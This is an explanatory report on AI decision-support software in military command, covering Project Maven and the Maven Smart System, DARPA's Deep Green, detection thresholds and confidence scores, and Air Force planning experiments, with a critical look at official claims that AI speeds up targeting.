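# AI decision support in military command: why it is built, how people rely on it, and what official accounts prove

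## What is a military AI decision-support system?

A military decision-support system is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who then makes a decision. The decision can concern almost anything armed forces do: which supply convoy leaves first, whom to detain and for how long, which building to bomb, how a rival government will answer a mobilisation. The software does not carry out the decision, unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

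*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates computer aids of this kind to the 1970s, when programmers built them as elaborate decision trees. A rule-based aid might work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Machine-learning software derives its rules from examples instead. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains the process in its opening observations to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. Developers train the software on objects labelled "missile", the software builds its own model of what a missile looks like, and it then rates how closely a new object matches. Such a system can handle problems that nobody could write out as rules, but it can also fail in ways that no tester foresaw, and its user may be unable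 to find out why it gave a particular answer.

### The techniques

In these systems, "AI" refers to several techniques that go wrong in different ways, so Wood and colleagues want people to stop using the word.

Image recognition finds and labels things in pictures or video, such as a tank, an aircraft or a face. Clearview AI has offered Ukraine a face-recognition system and claims to hold two billion images from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues consider the system's reliability unclear.

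Data fusion joins reports from different sensors into one picture. MetaConstellation, a product of the US software company Palantir, draws on satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and alerts operators when the data meet a condition they have set. (That description rests on Palantir's own marketing, which, Wood and colleagues complain, journalists often echo without scrutiny.)

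Prediction estimates something that nobody has observed. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes Skynet, a US National Security Agency program. Skynet reportedly used machine-learning algorithms to compare people's travel and contacts in records from Pakistan's mobile phone network, and scored each person as a possible courier for a terrorist organisation. A high score meant that someone's phone records looked like a courier's, even if nobody had seen that person carry a message.

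Optimisation searches many possible plans or allocations for the one that does best on a chosen measure, such as the shortest route or the fewest losses. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool for US Army planners that took a rough concept for an operation and worked out schedules, routes, enemy reactions, losses and supplies together, since each affects the others. In a trial resembling the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine's work from a person's, the tool compared favourably with human planners.

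Large language models summarise reports, draft briefings and answer questions in ordinary language. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) says that Anthropic's model Claude helps analyse intelligence and prioritise possible targets inside the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI command and targeting platform.

A system's output matters as much as its technique. A modest tool might classify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A more ambitious one, in an example from the ICRC, gives 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and recommends long-range artillery as the best response. The second output depends on assumptions about allegiance, danger and tactics that camera images cannot confirm. The ICRC urges particular caution over tools that predict or recommend.

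### Three levels of command

NATO defines "command and control" as the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders in directing forces and carrying out orders. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, call this definition both straightforward and elusive. Command and control is easier to understand when split by level.

At the strategic level, leaders decide whether and why to fight. Software might help them assess a crisis by detecting early signs of an attack or simulating how an adversary would respond to a threat. When Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2024, they found few details of any such use.

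Operational command is about how to run a campaign. Staff officers analyse the mission, develop several courses of action (alternative plans) and test them in wargames, estimating throughout what the enemy will do. The commander then picks one. Park and colleagues, one of whom works at South Korea's defence ministry, have designed a system to automate these steps, in which a language model interprets the operational plan and other software analyses terrain and enemy forces. They point out that every friendly plan depends on the forecast of the enemy's plan, so a mistake in that forecast can undermine all the options at once. Their system exists only on paper, and they note that public evaluations of complete planning systems are scarce.

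Tactical command concerns a particular engagement. At this level, the software might use live intelligence to recommend a target and the weapon best placed to hit it.

The levels overlap. Nadibaidze and colleagues, for instance, count drawing up target lists as operational and choosing a weapon in battle as tactical. Trabucco and Larsen argue that AI has moved from individual weapons into planning and command at every level, but the public evidence is much better for the lower two levels than for the top one.

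### The targeting cycle

Most of the controversy concerns targeting. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses the published doctrine of several armed forces into a four-phase cycle. In practice, staffs move back and forth between the phases and sometimes work on several at once.

The first step in the cycle is to set goals for what the attacks should achieve. Blanchard and Bruun think meaningful help from AI at this step is probably "more of an aspiration than an actuality", though wargaming software may influence the goals indirectly.

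Staff then look for possible targets, check them, list them and choose a means of attack for each. By most accounts, software is already used at this stage. It can flag a person whose daily movements resemble those of known suspects, rank possible targets, propose a munition and estimate harm to nearby civilians.

In the third phase, mission execution, forces locate the target again, track it and strike. Decision-support systems can show them where the target is and which weapons are available. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system, for example, reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. Autonomous weapons operate only in this phase.

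After a strike, somebody has to work out what it did. Software can help assess the damage and write the report, and the findings inform the next round of targeting.

Most of the work of targeting is done before anyone authorises a strike. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of it. International debate has for years concentrated on autonomy in the weapon, which is used at the last stage, while software has been spreading through the earlier stage in which people decide what to look at.

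### When a person approves a machine's list

In principle, a decision-support system is clearly different from an autonomous weapon, and Blanchard and Bruun explain the difference by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

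The same machine can fall into either category, depending on its setting. The Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, has a manual mode in which the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it. It also has an "auto-fire" mode in which it engages without the operator.

Ranking is a more serious problem because it narrows the officer's choices in advance. Suppose that software scores ten thousand phone users and passes the top hundred to an officer for approval. The officer formally makes a hundred decisions, but the ranking has already excluded 9,900 people and set the order in which the rest appear. The officer can reject a wrong name only if the file contains evidence of the error, and the same software may have assembled the file. In his study for the ICRC, Holland Michel adds that a complex system can merge several steps, each of which once involved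 a person, into one output. The human can then only approve or reject the whole plan, which amounts to a single judgement about whether to rely on the system.

Governments usually answer such worries by pointing to a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. A human "on the loop" supervises and can step in, but the action goes ahead if they do nothing. Armed forces often describe decision-making as a loop, after the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who divided it into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Software can do most of the observing and orienting, and propose the decision too, while a human remains in the loop. The term "human in the loop" does not specify how long the person has to decide, what other information they can see, or whether they ever refuse. Nadibaidze and colleagues conclude that having a human in or on the loop does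 not guarantee any particular quality of human involvement.

The ICRC holds that international humanitarian law requires people to make the legal judgements themselves, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Commanders may use software to inform that judgement, but the ICRC doubts that someone who relies solely on one system's output has met the duty to assess information from all available sources.

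So the case for treating decision support as safer than an autonomous weapon depends on how often people catch the machine's mistakes. The main reason to doubt that they catch enough of them is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

### Deep Green and the founding of Project Maven

The idea of automating a commander's planning is much older than language models. In 2007 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, invited bids for Deep Green, a system that would predict the results of a commander's plans during a battle.

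A commander using Deep Green would sketch a plan on a screen and talk it through, and a component called Commander's Associate would convert the sketch and speech into a formal course of action. A second component, Blitzkrieg, would simulate that plan against the other side's options. Existing combat models tended to produce a spread of casualty figures around a middle result. Blitzkrieg would instead generate different kinds of outcome, such as one side collapsing quickly, one side breaking off and leaving the other to decide whether to pursue, or both withdrawing with heavy losses. A third component, Crystal Ball, would compare these futures with reports from the actual battle, revise the likelihood of each, drop the improbable ones and prompt the staff to prepare for those that were becoming likelier. Colonel John Surdu, who ran the programme, gave its targets in an interview for AFCEA's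 *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*. The system was to analyse three options for each side in under 30 minutes in the first phase, and in three minutes by the end of the third.

Surdu insisted that people would generate the options and make the decisions, while the software would explore the consequences. DARPA wrote in the solicitation, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid*, that "leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action." It still intended to fund some machine-generated options, starting with "clever mutations" of human ones.

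DARPA's budget papers show that Deep Green's schedule slipped. In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), the agency wrote that the system would "radically reduce" planning time and cut the number of staff officers in an operations centre. It planned to finish moving the technology into fielded command systems in fiscal year 2011. The next year's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) listed a first prototype and trials with military operators in simulation, but integration into fielded systems and exercises against a live, thinking opponent had both been delayed until 2012. Funding was also falling, from $13.7 million for 2011 to a request of $4.2 million for 2012. Neither entry gives a figure for how often the system's forecasts were right, and the transfer to the Army was still only planned.

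Project Maven began with a far narrower job. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set it up on 26 April 2017 in a two-page memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). US drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Work wanted computer vision that would detect and classify objects in footage from the campaign against Islamic State and alert analysts to them. The team was to build it into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. It started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the Department of Defense said it would focus first on 38 classes of object. By the end of the year, military intelligence units were using the software in operations against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The memorandum also called for similar technology in other areas of defence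 intelligence after the work on drone video.

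## How does the Maven Smart System produce a recommendation?

The Maven Smart System gathers data from many sensors, picks out possible targets with image recognition, puts them on a shared map and suggests which aircraft or artillery unit could strike each one. People check the detections and approve the strike. Before an officer approves it, several pieces of software and the people who configured them have shaped what is on the screen.

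Much of the detail about how Maven produces a recommendation is secret. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army developed the platform but deliberately omits the specifics of its use. Most other public information comes from the Pentagon and Palantir, which both have an interest in showing the system at its best.

### From drone video to artillery

Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018, after employees protested against its involvement in military AI. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Palantir was at first one supplier among many. Probasco counts at least 21 companies. A contractor called ECS Federal brought them in, dropped them and sometimes gave two or more the same task. Palantir later became joint lead contractor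 and the main supplier of the user interface and workflow software. Other companies supplied image-recognition algorithms, so Palantir did not necessarily build the software that detects the objects shown on its interface.

The project's purpose also changed, from helping analysts watch drone video to building a tool for directing artillery. The Army had first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with the project. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer in charge, wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, and found willing partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice. The corps developed the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, beginning in 2020. Soldiers practised the whole sequence from finding a target to firing live rounds at a practice target, while engineers watched, collected complaints and revised the software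 in 90-day cycles. Probasco found that this caused friction with the intelligence community, which had other plans for the money.

### Collection and detection

A truck with a long cylinder on its back, parked in a yard beside a warehouse, could be a mobile missile launcher or a water tanker.

Maven can take in commercial and military satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources by 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whom CSIS cites. Before Maven, analysts sometimes worked from printouts collected from terminals in different places. Cukor has said that they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

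Image-recognition software then searches the photograph. For each patch that resembles something it has learned to find, it produces a label and a score, usually between 0 and 1. A designer or administrator sets a detection threshold, the lowest score at which the software shows a detection to the user. Maven puts yellow boxes around detected objects, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. If the truck scores just below the threshold, it gets no box, and an analyst working through the boxes has no particular reason to look at that yard.

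A lower threshold finds more launchers but also wrongly boxes more other trucks. As an invented example, suppose the satellite's images show 10,000 trucks, of which 100 are launchers. At a low threshold, the software boxes 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly boxes 2 per cent of the other trucks. At a high threshold, those rates fall to 60 per cent and 0.2 per cent.

| Setting | Launchers boxed | Launchers missed | Other trucks boxed | Share of boxes that are right |
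| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low threshold, 100 launchers | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| High threshold, 100 launchers | 60 | 40 | 20 | 75% |
| Low threshold, 10 launchers | 9 | 1 | 200 | 4% |

A unit that fears an imminent missile attack might reasonably accept the false alarms in the first row, but it would then need enough analysts to check 288 boxes, most of them wrong. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up targeting without losing analytical rigour. That claim is hard to assess because CSIS gives neither the system's thresholds nor its error rates.

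Some evidence suggests that users notice when detection goes wrong. Soldiers told Probasco's team that an algorithm had become less accurate when the weather changed, and that they had worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. However, these users had engineers close at hand, and the fault showed up repeatedly, which made it much easier to spot than a single mislabelled truck.

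### What a confidence score means

The model computes a score for each label from the image, but a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the label has a 90 per cent chance of being right. To check this, testers have to collect many detections that scored about 0.9 and count how many were correct. If nine in ten were, the score is "calibrated" and can be used as a probability for images like those in the test.

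It may not hold for other images. The table's third row has the same software and threshold as the first, but launchers are ten times rarer, and the share of correct boxes falls from 31 to 4 per cent. Snow, an unfamiliar camera angle or an enemy's decoys could also distort the scores.

Even a well-calibrated score applies only to the label. The model compares the truck with the categories its developers gave it, and if they did not include water tankers, "launcher" may be the closest match. The score does not indicate whether the truck belongs to the enemy, whether it is still there, whether anyone is asleep in the warehouse, or whether an attack would be lawful.

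If the screen marks every detection with the same yellow box, one that barely passed the confidence threshold looks the same as one that scored 0.99. Showing the score fixes this, but people may misread it as the probability that the target is valid. CSIS does not say which method Maven uses.

### Fusion and display

Next, the software has to determine whether a radar return from the same yard and an intercepted radio signal come from the truck in the photograph. Sensors often store their data in formats that other systems cannot read, so the platform converts the data to a common model. In that model, the truck has a single record with a location, a type and a history, and other reports can be attached to it. The truck then appears on a map with everything else.

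A mistake here can merge two trucks into one, or count the same evidence twice. In the launcher example, 1 truck in 100 was a launcher before the photograph, so the odds were 1 to 99. At the low threshold, a launcher is 45 times as likely as another truck to get a box (90 per cent against 2 per cent), which makes the odds 45 to 99, or a probability of 31 per cent. A second report that is ten times as likely for a launcher as for any other truck raises the odds to 450 to 99, or a probability of 82 per cent. If that report only repeats the evidence from the photograph, the probability should have stayed at 31 per cent.

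That calculation is correct only if the second report is independent of the photograph. If the report is another headquarters' summary of the same photograph, the probability is still 31 per cent. On a map, both cases can look like two sources that agree. The user can tell them apart only if the record shows where each item came from and when.

The platform restricts the data each user sees by role and security clearance, which lets allies share it safely. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a product sheet for the company's target-management software, gives the example of an imagery analyst who sees only the stages "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". Such an analyst might have doubts about the truck and never learn what happened to it after those two stages.

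### Nomination and ranking

The truck becomes a candidate target when somebody nominates it. Target Workbench shows targets on a board with a column for each stage, from identification through the strike to damage assessment. Users move each target across the board and can attach photographs and documents to it. The software logs changes, and administrators decide which approvals a sensitive target needs.

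According to Palantir's product sheet, the board can also display warnings about the age of the intelligence, its "decay time" (how quickly it goes out of date) and nearby entries on the no-strike list, which records places that forces must not attack. These are probably the most useful features on the sheet, since a detection score leaves this information out. They depend on careful record-keeping. A launcher can drive away within the hour, so its six o'clock photograph should expire quickly. A warehouse can be put to a new use and look the same from above, and if nobody has updated the no-strike list, the board will show no warning.

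Palantir's software then helps set priorities among the targets, using the commander's "high-payoff target list" of the kinds of target whose loss would hurt the enemy most. Suppose the commander values a launcher at 10 and an artillery piece at 4. Sorted by value alone, a truck identified as a possible launcher comes first. But if there is only a 31 per cent chance that it is a launcher, its expected value is 3.1, while an artillery piece identified with 95 per cent certainty has an expected value of 3.8 and should rank above it. The product sheet does not give a formula for setting priorities. According to the sheet, users can sort and group targets themselves, which helps those who have time to question the order they were given.

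### Matching and approval

The platform proposes and ranks forces that could strike a chosen target. In the Pentagon demonstrations that CSIS describes, the user compares options on measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. A jet with a large bomb might reach the truck in 12 minutes, and a drone with a small missile in 40. The jet would rank first on time, but the drone might rank first if the software ranked by likely harm to people in the warehouse. CSIS notes that the same interface holds information about civilian populations, but does not mention civilian harm as a ranking measure.

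The default option, which takes effect if the user accepts the screen unchanged, matters most at this point. A designer could preselect the jet, list both options with neither selected, or require the user to give a reason for choosing either. The public accounts do not show which of these designs Maven uses.

After picking a weapon, the user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those transfers were slow and no doubt introduced errors, but they also gave more people a chance to look at the target.

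In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Much of what follows that decision can be automatic. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* cites Palantir representatives as saying that the software can connect the sensor to the weapon after a person approves a target. In one example, it sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. The pilot is a second human check, but perhaps a weak one, since he or she may never see the evidence for the target. In trials, a soldier gave approval on a phone or tablet. Palantir's UK defence lead said that armed forces choose how much to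 automate, within the law.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, denies that AI is picking targets. He told CBS in October 2026 that targeting is a process, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Sankar is right that a person has to approve the strike on the truck, but the software may be why anyone noticed the truck, why it was first in the queue and why the jet was at the top of the list of weapons.

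### What language models added

In Maven, large language models let users ask the system questions and search large amounts of text. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. The models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections.

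Palantir supplies these functions through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished company documents, describes one tool for analysing uploaded files, another for building assistants with access to an organisation's information, and a third for creating new functions without writing code. A separate feature helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. Officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) say the military uses the platform to process about 6 million pages of text a day.

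With these tools, an analyst could ask what has been happening at the warehouse and get the answer that launcher activity there has increased since May. That answer could be based on forty detections, all of the same water tanker, which parks there every morning. An analyst can check one detection by looking at the picture under its yellow box. To check the answer, the analyst has to open all forty, which is possible only if the designers made the answer link to its sources and show their dates. The designers also choose which documents the model searches, and so which ones cannot inform its answer.

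Until 2026, the language model behind these tools was Anthropic's Claude. Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and CSIS says Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models there. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on how the military could use Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later, Sankar said the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models (which anybody can download) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People who build applications on the platform choose among them. Accounts that say Maven uses Claude, such as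 Park and colleagues', are therefore out of date.

Sankar said that the change had no operational impact. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Neither cited test results, and both had reasons to play down the loss of a supplier. Michael also called it a mistake to have depended on any single model, which seems fair. But two models can summarise the same reports differently, and staff who have learned where one tends to go wrong must learn this again for the next.

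### The spread of the platform

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a contract to extend the system from a limited group of operators to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Defense News, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). NATO bought its own version in March 2025. In an announcement quoted by Janes, the alliance promised better "intelligence fusion and targeting", better planning and faster decisions. Vice Admiral Morley, also quoted by Janes, was more cautious, saying that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

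The number of US users passed 20,000 in May 2025. In September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defence, said it had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the increase to the Iran war and said the Pentagon was extending the platform to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau.

Many of these people probably never handle a target. The Marine Corps, for instance, has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. About 5,500 Marines used the platform in the month before an August 2026 training summit. At that time, only certain Marine units had licences, and only on the military's secret-level network. Since 1 October, all Marine commands, including the reserves, have been able to get accounts on any network they are cleared for. The order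 expanding access describes the platform as serving "all Joint functions", according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

As the platform grows, evidence from its early days becomes a less reliable guide. The soldiers who noticed failing algorithms and switched them off belonged to the corps that had helped develop the system, and they could take a problem straight to an engineer. Few of its 100,000 current users can be in that position.

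## Why do militaries want faster decisions, and does AI deliver them?

Governments that buy systems like Maven argue mostly that the side that decides faster should win. They also argue that sensors collect more than people can look at, that armed forces are short of staff, and that rivals are building the same tools. Most of the public evidence comes from exercises and from organisations that want the software to succeed. It gives good reason to think that AI greatly speeds up particular steps, but much weaker reason to think that the whole process, from first sighting to strike, has sped up as much.

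### The official case

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that rests on competition. In it Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and tells his staff that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". (Alignment usually means how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth does not define it.)

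This argument assumes that rivals are adopting AI quickly, that adopting it sooner brings a real military advantage, and that fielding a faulty system early does less harm than fielding a good one late. Hegseth asserts the last assumption without evidence, and it can hardly be true of every system. The strategy covers office work as well as decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps that ends in a strike). A faulty tool for ranking targets can get the wrong people killed, which is far worse than the time wasted by a faulty tool for drafting personnel forms.

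Much of the speed Hegseth wants is in purchasing. He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and gives a new board the power to waive any requirement not in statute. Managers of the main projects must report monthly on how quickly they deploy software and how long an operational cycle takes. Figures for usage and "mission impact" will largely decide which projects keep their funding. A team that stopped for a month to fix an error would look worse on most of these measures.

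British officials make a similar argument. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) calls the review's guiding idea "tempo dominance", meaning that the side that learns and adapts fastest wins. In the 2025 review, the UK government plans a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors, the people who decide, and weapons of every kind. Its stated benefit is "choice and speed in deciding" how to destroy a target.

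The UK Ministry of Defence's case for its Digital Targeting Web relies on Ukraine's experience. When the ministry announced more than £1 billion for the web, it wrote that early in the war Ukrainian forces could find the enemy and attack "quickly and at scale", and that this let them stop the encircling Russian advance (UK Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*). That may well be right, but it is a British summary of a Ukrainian success. It does not separate the effect of fast targeting from other reasons the advance failed, such as Russia's supply problems, or the effect of AI from that of ordinary drones, radios and maps. It is also unclear how anyone will tell whether the British version works. WiredGov's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* criticises "a dearth of outcome metrics".

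NATO emphasised data when it bought Maven. In *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by NATO's communications and information agency (NCIA), General Markus Laubenthal said the platform would help NATO "leverage complex data, accelerate decision-making" and so add operational value. The volume of data is a real problem. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Most of those images presumably contain nothing a commander needs, though, so the software's value depends on whether it finds the few that do.

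The staffing argument is that software lets a small team do a large team's work. AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that with Maven, 20 to 50 soldiers can do battlefield data analysis that once took hundreds or even thousands. The British review also describes a "workforce crisis", but says there is no scope for cutting regular troops, even as the forces rely more on autonomy. It proposes automating a fifth of human resources, finance and commercial work by July 2028 and moving soldiers from back offices to the front line. In targeting, software saves staff only if checking its output takes fewer people than doing the work by hand.

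### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known evidence on staffing comes from Probasco's 2024 study of the 18th Airborne Corps. Using Maven, the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient such cell in US history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

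Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon intelligence officials and contractors. The researchers also watched one development exercise in June 2023, but they did not run a trial of the platform. They do not report how many targets either cell handled in an hour, how many mistakes each made, or who judged the two to be equal.

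The cells also worked in very different conditions. The Iraq cell was fighting a war, while the corps was firing at practice targets with company engineers sitting beside the soldiers. The two head counts may not cover the same jobs either. Probasco writes that 20 people were "in" the corps's cell but that the Iraq cell "benefitted" from 2,000. If the larger number includes analysts elsewhere who supplied the cell with intelligence, a fair count for Maven would include the analysts, engineers and contractors who supported the 20. Twenty years of better satellites and networks would also have saved some labour without any AI.

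Even so, a hundredfold difference leaves plenty of room for error. If the true saving were only tenfold, it would still be large.

Army leaders want to go further, to 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes wording in which the system would help "a commander" process the thousand, and a single commander would have 3.6 seconds for each. That is enough time to dismiss an obvious tractor but far too little to assess a strike near houses. The goal is therefore reasonable only if nearly all the decisions are easy and somebody has already sorted them from the hard ones.

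### The Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning software more directly, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies get about two weeks to write a tool for one part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Military battle managers then use the tool in a simulation.

In the first experiment, in 2025, the battle managers ran one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force said the software made planning seven times faster without increasing mistakes. This is a better design than comparing an exercise with a war twenty years earlier, because the same kind of people did the same kind of task with and without the software. But they always worked without the software first, so some of the improvement may have come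 from practice. Having half of them start with the prototypes would have controlled for this.

DASH 2, in July 2025, was about choosing weapons for targets. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Any multiple quoted from DASH needs an explanation of what it counts, because the software was 400 times faster per plan but 120 times faster in how long the user waits for a set of plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the figure of 400. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the speed-up at 16 times, as reported in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

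None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the plans. Claude said that some of the plans were not viable and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather. Ohlund said that the tools' error rates were similar to people's, and that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem. In practice, the manager would read the first few on the ranked list and would need the rest only if the ranking was wrong.

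DASH 3, that September, produced the most striking result. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that software drew up courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans passed. Henley also quotes Ohlund as saying that the software was "up to 90 per cent faster". (A fall from 19 minutes to less than one is about 95 per cent, so the official figures do not quite fit together.)

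Ohlund explained much of the professionals' poor performance in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under pressure. Most knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and, for security reasons, worked with unclassified stand-ins for their normal networks and data. The software received the same material, but the company behind the winning tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. Organisers added the weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it.

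The comparison also sets the best of seven teams' tools against typical human performance. The Air Force did not publish the average tool's score or the best crew's. It also did not publish a score for people planning with the software's help, which is how it intends to use these tools. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on.

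DASH 3 suggests that software can keep track of far more unfamiliar detail than a tired officer, and newer models are probably better at this than those of 2025. But DASH 3 is weak evidence about experienced staff doing work they know. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. He also pointed out that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If every step took equally long, generating them instantly would shorten the process by about 8 per cent.

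### One fast step and one slow one

Suppose staff need six hours to detect and identify a target and another two to approve a strike. If new software cuts detection and identification to six minutes, the supplier can truthfully advertise that this step is 60 times faster, but the commander still waits more than two hours.

| Case | Detection | Approval | Total | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
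| Before the software | 6 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours | – |
| Faster detection | 6 minutes | 2 hours | 2 hours 6 minutes | 3.8 times |
| Instant detection | 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 times |
| What a 60-fold gain requires | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 60 times |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 0.75 and *s* is 60, which gives 3.8. The overall speedup cannot exceed 4 while approval takes two hours, however fast the detection software gets. To make the whole process 60 times faster, officers would have to approve each strike in two minutes.

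The six hours are invented, but two hours for approval is realistic. In an exercise described in the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, the corps completed its review of sensitive targets "within two hours" with the help of software.

With many targets, the slow step also creates a queue. Suppose one team detects targets and one cell can approve up to 12 a day. Before the software, the team finds four targets a day and the cell approves them all. With the software, the team finds 240 a day, but the cell can still approve only 12. Strikes triple, and about 228 targets are waiting at the end of the first day, many of them already out of date. The commander can set up 19 more approval cells, discard most of the candidates or shorten the checks, which is the easiest option.

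Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days "into seconds", DefenseScoop reported. He did not name the tools or the processes. The claim is believable for a single step, such as searching images. If it covered everything from sighting a target to striking it, people would have almost no time to approve anything.

### 13,000 targets in 38 days

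The largest figure that officials cite for Maven comes from the Iran war. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in May 2026 that US forces had used the platform to strike "13,000 targets in 38 days", which works out to about 342 a day.

Stanley did not compare this with anything. CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, "a tenfold increase" over what was possible before the platform, but it does not say which earlier campaign it used for comparison or how it arrived at the number. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS credits language models with a further fivefold gain in targeting speed, also without giving a baseline.

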